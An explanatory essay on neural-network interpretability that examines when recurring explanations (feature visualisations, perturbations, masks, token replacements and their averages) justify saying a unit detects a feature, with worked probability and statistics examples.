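# Recurring explanations as evidence of what a unit in a neural network detects

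## What it means to say that a unit detects something

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic automatically, and nobody writes down what any part of the network is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards, often by taking one small part, looking at the inputs that make it respond strongly, and giving it a name such as "curve detector", "dog-head detector" or "year neuron".

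Researchers often conclude that a unit detects a feature because the feature appears in most of the explanations they produce for the unit, one from each of many inputs. This repeated appearance is called recurrence, and the inference from recurrence to "it detects this" is a consistency claim. The inference can be wrong because the explanation method or the collection of inputs can produce the same repetition by itself. Whether the inference is justified depends on what "detects" means and on how often the feature would have appeared anyway.

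### Units, features and explanations

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input, and that number is its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a similarly broad definition, any scalar function of the network's inputs. The simplest unit is a single neuron. In image networks, researchers often study a channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the picture and so produces a grid of numbers. They average the grid or take its largest value to get a single number. A weighted combination of a layer's neurons, known as a direction in activation space, is also a unit.

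A feature is a property of inputs that a unit may respond to, such as a curve or a date. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, also treat a feature as a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the property is present. To ask what a unit detects is then to ask which of these functions best matches the unit's activation. Researchers cannot compare the two on every possible image, so they use a probing set, the inputs on which they examine the unit. Broden, a probing set that the textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes, holds 60,000 images with labels for over 1,000 visual concepts, from colours to street scenes. If a unit responds to something that no image in the probing set contains, researchers will give it some other label, or none.

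An explanation is whatever a method returns about a unit: an image, a mask over an image, a set of words or a label. Activation maximisation produces an image by changing an input step by step to raise the chosen unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, and if the unit responds strongly to wheels, something like a wheel gradually appears. A researcher can also start from a real photograph or sentence and alter it to raise or lower the activation. This alteration is called a perturbation.

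Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. In the image classifier InceptionV1, neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) checked whether cars and cats shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not, because the optimised images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Language models also have polysemantic units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

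One suspected cause is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and so spreads each feature over several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number that depends on the input. A penalty during training keeps most of the f's at zero for any one input. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons with a dictionary of 4,096 such directions, and one of the resulting f's was active mainly on Arabic script. The literature calls these "features", which is confusing. An SAE feature gives one number per input and is therefore a unit; whether it matches some feature of the text is the thing to find out. Nor have SAEs made neurons obsolete as objects of study: Arora, Wu and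 colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers form as sparse a basis as SAE features do.

### Four meanings of "detects"

Let F be some feature. People who write that a unit detects F may mean any of the following:

1. F recurs in the explanations that a method gives for the unit.
2. F is common among the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
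3. The activation tracks F over the whole input distribution, so that it is high when F is present and low when F is absent.
4. Adding F to an input raises the activation, and removing F lowers it.

Recurrence is the easiest of these to establish, since a researcher only has to count how often the same explanation appears. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues applied activation maximisation to a family of InceptionV1 neurons and got images of curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for making its images differ. Taken alone, this result shows only what activation maximisation produces for these neurons.

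We can learn something about a unit from what its strongly activating inputs have in common, but only a limited amount. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of those curve neurons, 3b:379, are photographs of clocks, and someone who looked only at them might call it a clock detector. A label can also fit every strongly activating input and still be too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit activates only on the first three. "Pet" and "animal" both fit those three pictures. A check limited to activating inputs can't distinguish the two labels, because they differ only on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

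Whether a unit tracks something depends on how often it activates when that thing is present and how often it activates when it is absent. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) reports both rates for neurons in a scene classifier. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways), activated on 95.5% of pictures of central reservations and 85.0% of pictures without one, so the mere fact that it activates is almost no evidence of a central reservation. For neuron 22 and skyscrapers, the rates were 99.4% and 54.9%. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, since only 19.7% of the pictures without a central reservation pushed neuron 43 above 40% of its maximum.

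The Arabic-script unit does far better. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The unit misses some Arabic, such as the common prefix "al-", for which a different SAE feature is active instead. Bricken and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.74 between the unit's activation and their measure of Arabic script.

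Even for well-studied units, the claim that a unit tracks a feature can be contentious. Cammarata and colleagues labelled over 800 images by hand and found that strong activation of neuron 3b:379 reliably indicated a curve. But the neuron seemed to be barely active or off for most of the images with curves. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They proposed weighting each case by the size of its activation, and on that measure curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. One reason to do this is that large activations probably affect later layers more. But the weighting also shifts the claim back towards inputs that activate the neuron strongly, where there was already little doubt about the label.

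The standard for calling a unit a detector has sometimes been very low. Network Dissection, a method that compares a channel's most active regions with outlines drawn by people, counts a channel as a detector of a concept if the overlap is more than 4% of the combined area. *Learned Features* notes that one ImageNet classifier has 95 dog channels by that standard.

A unit's activation can track F well because the unit responds to something correlated with F. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but in fact responds to markings specific to a hospital. If this hospital treated the sickest patients, opacity would be common among the strongly activating X-rays, and the activation would track opacity fairly well in that data. Changing F while holding other things fixed exposes the error. In this example, adding opacity to a clear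 scan from another hospital would not change the activation. To test the curve neurons, Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset.

Adding a cat's face to a picture should raise the activation of 4e:55, but a high activation doesn't imply that the picture contains a cat's face, because a car may also cause one.

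These differences also matter in real cases. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scored descriptions of language-model units separately on several tests. One tested whether text written to fit the description activates the unit, and another tested whether the unit activates strongly only on text that fits. The paper then looked at the top tenth of descriptions on a popular single score, which measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activations from its description. These descriptions did only marginally better than the rest of the sample on the first test, and worse on the second.

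None of the four claims shows that the network uses the unit. An activation can follow F perfectly and still have no effect on the later layers. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL whose explanations, written by GPT-4, had scored especially well. On average, 64% of the test strings that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and half of the strings that activated it fitted the explanation. To test whether the network used the neurons, they took tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt with a different year. If the network relied on that neuron for the year, the answer should have changed accordingly, but they found little or no such effect. Bricken and colleagues raise the same worry about SAE features,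 which could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that the network doesn't use. They addressed it for the Arabic unit by setting its activation to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic script.

### What one explanation is worth, and what many might add

An input has many properties, and a strong activation does not show which of them mattered. If the input shows a dog with a tennis ball, the unit may be responding to the dog, the ball or both. An optimised image is less ambiguous, because everything in it is there to raise the activation, but it may show only one of several kinds of input that strongly activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe unit 143 in a middle layer of InceptionV1, whose optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no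 eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

Several explanations can therefore eliminate candidates. A second photograph with a dog and no ball counts against the ball, and a third with fur and no face counts against the face. This works to the extent that the incidental features vary between explanations. If every photograph of a dog in the probing set also contains grass, a hundred of them are no better than one for telling whether the unit detects dogs or grass.

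The value of the recurrence can be put as a ratio. Fix a rule in advance for what counts, say that F appears in at least eight of ten explanations, and fix one of the meanings of "detects". Then

likelihood ratio = P(F recurs, if the unit detects F) / P(F recurs, if it does not)

and Bayes' rule gives the update: the odds after seeing the recurrence are the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

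In an invented example, a researcher suspects that a channel detects dog fur and, before producing any explanations, puts the odds at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Suppose fur recurs in the explanations for 90% of the channels that detect it and 30% of those that do not. Recurrence is then three times as likely if the channel detects fur (0.9/0.3 = 3), so observing it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Out of 1,000 such channels, 100 detect fur, and fur recurs for 90 of them. It also recurs for 270 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 360 channels with recurring fur therefore detect it, and a researcher who concluded from recurrence that a channel detects fur would be wrong 75% of the time.

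Now suppose the second rate, the rate of false recurrence, is 0.03. The ratio is then 30, the odds become 30 to 9, and the probability is 77% instead of 25%, although the explanations might look exactly the same in both cases. Improving the first rate does much less. If a method never missed a true fur detector but still produced recurring fur for 30% of the other units, the probability would rise from 25% to only 27%.

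Ten explanations that all show fur can be no better evidence that a channel detects fur than one, because the explanations usually come from one method and one probing set. If each explanation of a channel that does not detect fur independently had a 0.3 chance of showing it, all ten would show it about six times in a million. But if something in the method puts fur into every image for 30% of these channels, the chance that all ten show it is still 0.3, and the nine images after the first add no evidence.

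The ratio also depends on what "detects" means. For 4e:55, cat faces could recur through a long series of explanations. That would be correct if the claim were only that cat faces are common among the strongly activating inputs, but a false recurrence if the claim were that the activation tracks cat faces. The stronger the claim, the more ways F can recur while the claim is false.

The false rate also depends on how F was chosen. Researchers often look at the explanations first and take F to be whatever recurs in them. The relevant false rate is then the chance that at least one feature would recur, which is higher than the chance for a feature named in advance. Yan and colleagues make a similar allowance in their mathematics, where the margin of error on a label's fit widens as the list of candidate labels grows.

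Measuring the false rate requires units that do not detect F, because the explanations alone are not enough to determine it. It would be rash to assume that the rate is close to zero, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions (randomly weighted combinations of a layer's neurons) often seem interpretable too, though less often than single neurons do.

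## Producing an explanation for each input

The procedure that produces the explanations affects how often a feature recurs even though the unit doesn't detect it. Most procedures change an input and measure the effect on the unit's activation. They differ in where they start, which changes they allow and when they stop.

### Activation maximisation from noise

Let a(x) be the unit's activation on an image x, where x is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. Because the network is differentiable, a researcher can compute the gradient ∇a(x), a list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation rises as the corresponding number in x rises. Activation maximisation starts from random noise x₀ and repeats the step

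xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇a(xₜ)

where η is the step size. The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps, often one or two hundred.

The researcher has to choose what a(x) measures. For an output class, it could be the class's raw score or the probability that the network computes from all the classes' scores. *Feature Visualization* recommends the raw score, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which can happen without adding anything from the chosen class to the image.

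Gradient steps alone produce an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. Researchers therefore add a regulariser. For example, they maximise a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, R(x) is large when neighbouring pixels differ a lot, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Another common regulariser randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The regulariser can itself make the images for different units look alike.

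Optimizing an image from random noise produces a pattern that is enough to activate the unit strongly. Each run takes under a minute, but runs from different noise usually end in similar images, so repeating the procedure adds little. Rewarding differences between the images makes them more varied, but *Feature Visualization* reports that this can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, generate an image whose activations resemble those of real image patches, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most strongly, each from a different photograph. They run these patches through the network and record how the activations of each channel in several layers are distributed over the patch. Then they start from a random image and change it until its activations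 have a similar distribution. To compare two distributions, they sort both lists of activations and add up the squared differences between values of the same rank.

Suppose a fur channel typically has activations of 5, 0, 0 and 0 at four positions in the patches. An image covered in fur would give 5, 5, 5 and 5, which matches the patches poorly even if it activates the unit more. The method therefore avoids the repeated patterns that activation maximisation tends to produce. Grass could still appear in the image if most of the patches contained it, so Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's activation.

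People find VITAL images easier to interpret than those from MACO, an earlier method that maximises activation. In a multiple-choice test, 42 participants answered questions about units inside the network correctly 95% of the time with VITAL and 89% with MACO. VITAL takes two to three minutes to produce an image, while MACO takes less than half a minute. But VITAL images are weak evidence of recurrence, because the procedure copies the statistics of patches that already activate the unit. If fur is common in the patches and the weights do not remove it, fur will appear in the image. In a preliminary analysis, Görgün and colleagues found that reference images chosen at random gave incoherent results, so the method can't easily do without selecting for activation.

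### Starting from real images

The same optimisation can start from a photograph, which gives an explanation for that input. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) applies this method without a regulariser to units near the end of an image classifier, starting from many photographs and from noise. In a network trained in the usual way, the activations rose easily, but the images looked meaningless and often much like the starting photograph.

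They then repeated the experiment with robust networks. To train a robust network, they changed each training image, within a fixed distance of the original, to increase the network's error as much as possible, and trained the network on the changed image. For a unit in a robust network, optimisation produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting photographs and from noise. The pattern also appeared in the unaltered test photographs that most strongly activated the unit, which is some evidence that it was not an artefact of the optimisation.

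One drawback of a robust network is that it is less accurate. Engstrom and colleagues report that theirs classified 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version. Another drawback is that it is a different network, so examining it can't show what a unit in the ordinary one detects.

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, obtained recognisable changes from an ordinary network. They maximised

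a(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

where g(x) is the list of activations in an early layer and the second term penalises distance from the photograph. They evaluated both terms on randomly cropped, slightly noisy copies, with the same crop for the new image and the original. Measuring the distance in pixels works less well, because it allows faint patterns all over the picture. Each pixel hardly changes, but the first layers of the network respond strongly to faint edges.

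If λ is too large, the photograph doesn't visibly change, and if it is too small, new objects appear all over it. The useful range varies a lot between networks but little between images, so a researcher can find one setting for each network and use it for every input. If the setting changed between inputs, some of the differences between their explanations would come from the setting.

The difference x′ − x₀ between the final image and the photograph is more useful for comparing inputs than x′ itself, which still contains much of what was in the photograph. This difference shows what would raise the activation from that starting point, but not whether the feature was already present. Hamblin and colleagues altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the class scores that the original had lowered the most, including the score for school buses. The iguana acquired bus-like features, although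 the network had found nothing bus-like in the original. In contrast, a photograph that already shows the feature as strongly as possible should hardly change.

They suggest covering the changed image with a mask that shows only the regions that contributed to the original activation. The mask has to use the same scale for all photographs, because if each had its own scale, even a photograph that contains nothing relevant would have a brightest region.

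Participants tried to predict which of two new images would activate a unit. They were right 58.4% of the time when given an altered photograph as an explanation, 55.9% when given the photograph that activated the unit most strongly, and 50.3% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%, so neither explanation helped much. But the test was deliberately hard, using images unlike the unit's strongest example.

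### Removing parts of an image

The simplest form of removal is occlusion, which doesn't need gradients. The researcher covers part of the image with a grey square, records how far the activation falls, then moves the square and repeats. This takes one run of the network for each position. Occlusion can miss features that occur more than once. If an image contains two dogs and either is enough to activate the unit, covering one of them barely changes the activation, so neither dog appears important in the resulting map.

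Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead use gradient steps to learn a mask that covers all the relevant regions at once. They applied it to class scores, but any unit's activation can take the place of the score. There are two versions:

- Deletion minimises λ × (area removed) + a(the image without that area).
- Preservation minimises λ × (area kept) − a(the image with only that area).

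If an image contains two dogs, deletion has to remove both, while preservation can keep either one. Both explanations are correct, but they look different, so a researcher counting recurring features should not mix them.

It is also unclear what "removing" part of an image should mean. Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing it with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of itself. Each replacement puts something new into the image, and the optimisation can exploit that. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing a pole. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by blurring, learning a coarse 28 × 28 grid of values and enlarging it, penalising ragged masks, and shifting the mask slightly at random. The optimisation took 300 steps per image.

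A mask shows where the relevant feature is but not what it is. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks picked out the face of a Pekinese dog, where the relevant feature could be the eyes, the flat nose or the texture of the fur. However, anyone can check a mask by editing the image. Another method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck as evidence for the class "truck". When Fong and Vedaldi obscured the bumper, the network's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

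### Deleting and replacing text

Nobody can make a word slightly more like another word in the way that one can make a pixel slightly brighter. Explanations of units in language models therefore often come from deleting or replacing whole tokens. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated this for all 18,432 neurons in the MLP layers of a small language model. For each neuron they began with the 20 passages from the training text that activated it most strongly, and did the following:

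1. They found the token with the highest activation and discarded everything after it. They then kept just enough of the preceding text for the activation to reach half its original value.
2. They replaced each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If this greatly reduced the activation, they counted the token as important.
3. They replaced each important token with words that DistilBERT, a second language model, considered likely in that position. They kept the new passage if it produced at least half the activation of the shortened one.
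4. They merged the results into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the earlier tokens that these require.

One graph describes a neuron that activates only when the token "idae" (as in "Gekkonidae", a family of geckos) appears somewhere before the phrase "category: reptiles". Finding this pattern by reading long passages would be slow. Processing the whole model took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor, or about nine seconds per neuron.

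A graph also predicts when its neuron will be active, and these predictions can be tested. Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten of the passages and tested it on the other ten. In the first layer, the graphs identified on average 84% of the tokens that strongly activated a neuron, and 67% of their predictions were right. In the last layer these figures were 68% and 38%, probably because neurons there respond to more abstract things that many different words can express. Both halves came from the 20 strongest passages, so even the good results are little evidence of how well a graph predicts moderate activation. The replacements extend the graphs to somewhat weaker activations. Shortening a passage can halve its activation, and replacing a word can halve it again, so a graph may include text with only a quarter of the original activation, though every replacement still starts from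 one of the strongest passages.

The counterpart of activation maximisation is to search for the text that activates a neuron most. A gradient step can change the numbers that represent a token, but the new numbers usually do not correspond to any token. The search must therefore try whole tokens or convert its results back into tokens. Foote and colleagues cite 2018 work by Poerner, Roth and Schütze, who found that synthetic text optimised this way did better than a simple search through a corpus.

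### What agreement between inputs means

Suppose that a researcher perturbs many images to raise a unit's activation, and all the perturbations look the same. What this means is easiest to see for a linear unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of the input values:

f(x) = w·x, so ∇f(x) = w

The gradient is w at every input. After T steps of size η, the perturbation is Tηw whether the starting image was a dog, a bus or noise. If the perturbation's length is limited to ε, the one that raises the activation most is always εw/‖w‖, which raises it by ε‖w‖.

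All perturbations therefore agree perfectly, and they are right, since w fully describes this unit. But a thousand inputs give no more information than one. The agreement also provides no information about the starting images, which is why Fong and Vedaldi object to treating the gradient as a map of what matters in a particular image. It also doesn't show that the unit has learned anything, because a linear unit with random weights would produce the same agreement.

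Most units are not linear functions of the input. A simple example is

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term in the sum is a hidden unit, which is active when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. An inactive hidden unit stays at zero under a small change to x, so it contributes nothing to the gradient:

∇f(x) = Σ vⱼwⱼ, summed over the hidden units active at x

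Different inputs activate different hidden units, so the gradient varies between inputs. It can also change during the optimisation. If hidden unit j is active during nⱼ of the steps, the total perturbation is η Σⱼ nⱼvⱼwⱼ. Two inputs give similar perturbations if the same hidden units are active for about the same number of steps, or if the contributions of different units happen to have a similar sum.

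We can apply this to a simplified version of a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Describe each image by two numbers, c for how much it resembles a cat and k for how much it resembles a car, and let

f = ReLU(c − 1) + ReLU(k − 1)

For a photograph of a cat with c = 3 and k = 0, the gradient is (1, 0), so the perturbation makes the image more like a cat. For a photograph of a car with c = 0 and k = 3, the gradient is (0, 1), and for an image containing both, it is (1, 1). For a picture of a chair with c = 0 and k = 0, the gradient is zero, so the optimisation can't start.

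Fifty photographs of cats would give fifty perturbations in the direction (1, 0), which would not distinguish the unit from a linear one that responds only to cats. Perturbations can share a direction because the unit responds to the same thing in every input or because the inputs are alike, and only varied inputs can show which.

If we instead remove parts of an image by multiplying each pixel by a mask value, the effect of changing that value depends on the pixel as well as the weight. For a linear unit, Fong and Vedaldi show that the gradient with respect to the mask is w multiplied by x₀, pixel by pixel. The explanations can then differ between images even though the unit applies the same weights to every image. If the explanations agree, the images must also have something in common. Removal can therefore pick out only what is already in the image, whereas an added perturbation can introduce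 new content, such as a school bus in an image of an iguana.

### Choosing the inputs and the size of the change

Inputs that strongly activate the unit are likely to contain something relevant, but if the researcher starts only from them, a feature can recur in the explanations just because it was common in those inputs. Suppose that 18 of the 20 photographs that most strongly activate a unit contain grass. Grass will then appear in about 18 of the 20 final images even if the optimisation does almost nothing. The researcher will have learned only that grass is common among strongly activating inputs, which was visible before the optimisation began.

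Looking only at the difference from the original reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Inputs chosen for their high activation often activate the same hidden units, so their gradients are similar. In the cat and car example, if the most strongly activating photographs all showed cats, the perturbations would all add more cat features. Strongly activating inputs also can't show whether adding the feature to an ordinary input would activate the unit.

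Random inputs avoid this selection but are harder to use. Many units are inactive on most inputs. For the Arabic-script unit, a random sample of 1,000 training tokens would contain only one or two in Arabic script. If the activation is the output of a ReLU, its gradient is zero whenever the unit is inactive, so the researcher has to optimise the ReLU's input instead. It is also less clear what the result explains. Starting from an image of an iguana is a fair way to find what would raise the score for school buses, but a poor way to explain the unit's response to iguanas.

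A better design would divide the activation range into bands, including one for inactive inputs, and draw the same number of inputs at random from each. The optimisation can then raise the activation of weak inputs and lower that of strong ones. If the perturbations add curves to images without any and remove them from images that have them, the curves can't just be left over from the starting images. Reporting results separately for each band would show whether recurrence depends on the strongest inputs.

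The inputs should also vary in content, because cats and cars could both fall in the top activation band. *Feature Visualization* reports that Nguyen, Yosinski and collaborators tried to reveal a unit's different facets by starting from deliberately diverse photographs, with only limited success.

The step size and the perturbation budget (the total change allowed) determine how much the starting input matters. Hamblin and colleagues found that a step size suitable for noise can be too large for a photograph, because the first few steps move the image so far from the original that it never returns. A budget can also be too large to have any effect. Engstrom and colleagues allowed a distance of up to 1,000 when they maximised activations from different starting points, but two colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, can be at most about 388 apart (the square root of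 224 × 224 × 3). Only the 200 steps of size 1 limited the change. They trained their robust networks with perturbations of length at most 3.

With so much freedom, the optimisation can replace most of the starting photograph. Agreement then shows mainly that many starting points lead to the same maximum, much as repeated runs from noise would. To add stripes to a photograph while keeping its content, Engstrom and colleagues stopped the optimisation as soon as the chosen unit's activation was higher than that of any other unit in the layer. But with a very small budget, the activation in an ordinary network can rise a lot without any visible change to the photograph.

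No single budget is correct, but the researcher should choose one before looking at the results and use it for every input. Trying a smaller and a larger budget is also worthwhile. A feature that appears only after the original photograph is no longer visible is weak evidence about how the unit responds to inputs like that photograph.

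## Combining the explanations and measuring what recurs

A researcher with fifty explanations of a unit can combine them in several ways. Averaging them pixel by pixel requires numerical explanations and works best when the feature is in the same place in each one. Clustering sorts the explanations into groups, which makes sense if the unit may respond to several different things. The researcher can also have someone name what each explanation shows and then count how often each name occurs. Counting works for text, and for images where a feature such as fur appears in different places, but the result depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the names.

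### What an average keeps

Suppose that the explanations are perturbations that raise a unit's activation, starting from n different inputs. We can write the perturbation of input i as

dᵢ = u + m + c + eᵢ

where u is due to the unit, m is what the method would add for any unit, c comes from what the inputs in the dataset have in common, and eᵢ is due to the single input. Real perturbations needn't split up this neatly, but the formula makes it clear what averaging does. The average is u + m + c + ē, where ē is the average of the eᵢ. If the eᵢ are unrelated to one another and have no common direction, ē is shorter than a typical eᵢ by a factor of √n. The other three parts stay the same however many perturbations the researcher averages.

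We therefore can't tell from an average which of u, m and c produced a pattern. If the unit contributed nothing and the regulariser put the same texture into every image, that texture would appear just as clearly in the average. Only comparisons with other units and other inputs can separate the three.

An average also makes the shared part look larger than it is. Call the squared length of a vector its energy, and suppose that every perturbation has length 1, with 20% of its energy in the shared part s = u + m + c and 80% in eᵢ. In an image with many thousands of pixels, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the only thing that two perturbations have in common is s. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is then about 0.2. In the average of 100 perturbations, the energy of the individual part falls from 0.8 to 0.008, and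 the cosine similarity between the average and s is

√(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.008)) ≈ 0.98

The average is an almost perfect picture of something that accounts for only a fifth of each perturbation. With more perturbations, the shared part can be smaller still:

| Energy in the shared part | One perturbation | Average of 10 | Average of 100 | Average of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
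| 5% | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

*Cosine similarity with the shared part, if the individual parts are unrelated.*

A clean average is therefore not evidence of high consistency. Splitting the perturbations into two halves and comparing their averages doesn't help either. If the shared part has 20% of the energy, the averages of two sets of 50 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, even though the similarity between any two individual perturbations is only 0.2.

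The length of the average does contain the missing information. If all n perturbations have length 1 and the average has length L, the mean cosine similarity between two different perturbations is exactly

r = (nL² − 1) / (n − 1)

L is 1 for 100 identical perturbations, 0.46 for r = 0.2, and about 0.10 for unrelated perturbations. If a researcher brightens the average to make it easier to see, the image no longer reflects L, and the three cases can look equally sharp.

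### Averaging over networks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, and to people it usually looks like noise. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) made ten copies of each of 200 ImageNet photographs for each of 270 classifiers, adding slightly different random noise to each copy. They perturbed every copy to mislead its classifier, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. The average for a photograph of a shark contained the outline of a shark.

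To test how recognisable these shapes were, Menn and colleagues showed people the averages and asked which of 20 classes each belonged to. Each quarter of the 200 averages went to a different group of twelve people. After discarding the best and worst score in each group, they report 80.7% accuracy for one attack algorithm, where guessing would give 5%. They also gave the perturbations to a classifier that was not among the 270. It named the class correctly for 56.0% of the averages, but for only 5.5% of the perturbations made with a single network.

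The averages also affected other networks. Menn and colleagues scaled all the perturbations to the same strength and added them to the photographs. The averages lowered the accuracy of four networks outside the 270 from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network lowered it to 63.3%. When they changed only the part of each photograph that contained the object, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack algorithm. Changing only the background left it at 60.6% or more, although the background was larger. The greater effect of changing the object shows that people weren't just reading the shapes into noise.

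This experiment, however, does not support a consistency claim about a hidden unit, because the perturbations changed the outputs of whole classifiers and came from 270 different networks instead of one. All 2,700 perturbations in an average also started from the same photograph. Averaging removed what was peculiar to one network or one noisy copy, but the photograph's contribution was the same every time, so it remained and produced the shark. Most of the averages were rough negatives of the photographed object, which reduced its contrast. When a researcher instead averages over many inputs to explain one unit, the content of any single photograph mostly disappears.

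The 2,700 perturbations in each average are also not fully independent evidence, because ten noisy copies perturbed against the same network share that network's peculiarities. But the shapes still appeared, more faintly, when Menn and colleagues left out the noise and averaged only 270 perturbations.

They also compared different attack algorithms on the same photograph, looking only at the area of the object. For a single network, the cosine similarity between the perturbations of two algorithms was between 0.13 and 0.31. Averaging over networks and noise raised it to between 0.43 and 0.64. It may have stayed well below 1 because each algorithm adds something of its own, which averaging over networks cannot remove.

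Averaging worked less well when the goal was to turn the photograph into a specific other class. When turning a hen into a cock, the networks consistently produced a larger, redder crest. But there are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, and the features that different networks added tended to cancel out.

### What to report besides the average

An average can look clean whether the individual explanations agree closely or only weakly, so a researcher should also report how similar they are. For perturbations, the simplest measure is the cosine similarity between each pair of changes x′ − x₀, not between the final images. Each perturbation appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the margin of error should be calculated by resampling the inputs.

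Cosine similarities between perturbations are easy to misjudge. Two images of pure random noise with 224 × 224 coloured pixels typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003 in magnitude, so 0.2 is far more than such noise would produce. Yet at 0.2, four fifths of each perturbation is still specific to its input. Pure noise is also too low a baseline, because regularisers make perturbations smooth, and smooth images resemble each other more by chance.

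Pixel-by-pixel similarity misses features that appear in different places in different explanations. If one perturbation adds fur at the top left and another adds it at the bottom right, their cosine similarity may be close to zero. So the researcher should also report the share of inputs whose explanation shows the feature, judged by a rule written down beforehand. The total has to include inputs for which the optimisation failed or produced nothing recognisable. A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If fur appears for 18 of 20 randomly chosen inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 70% to 97%.

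This share is only as reliable as the judgements behind it, so at least two people should judge the explanations separately. They should see one explanation at a time, mixed with explanations of other units, without knowing which unit each belongs to or what the researcher expects. Someone who has just seen fur in the averaged explanation, or in nineteen explanations in a row, is likely to see it in the next one too.

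Raw agreement between the raters can be misleading. Suppose two raters each report fur in 90 of 100 explanations and give the same answer for 84. If they had each chosen their 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, or hardly any agreement beyond chance. If each rater had reported fur in only 50 explanations, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

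### When an average matches none of the explanations

So far the formula has treated eᵢ as noise. But if a unit responds to different things in different inputs, some of what averaging removes is exactly what the researcher wants to know. A facet is one of several kinds of input that strongly activate the same unit, and a unit with two facets can be as simple as

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

As with the earlier cat-and-car unit, the gradient depends on which term is active. It is (1, 0) at the input (1, −1) and (0, 1) at (−1, 1). The mean of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from each. If x₁ measured cat features and x₂ car features, the average would be a faint cat on top of a faint car, and someone might conclude that the unit detects a combination of the two. Testing whether the average raises the activation wouldn't expose the mistake, because adding (0.5, 0.5) to (1,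 −1) raises the activation from 1 to 1.5.

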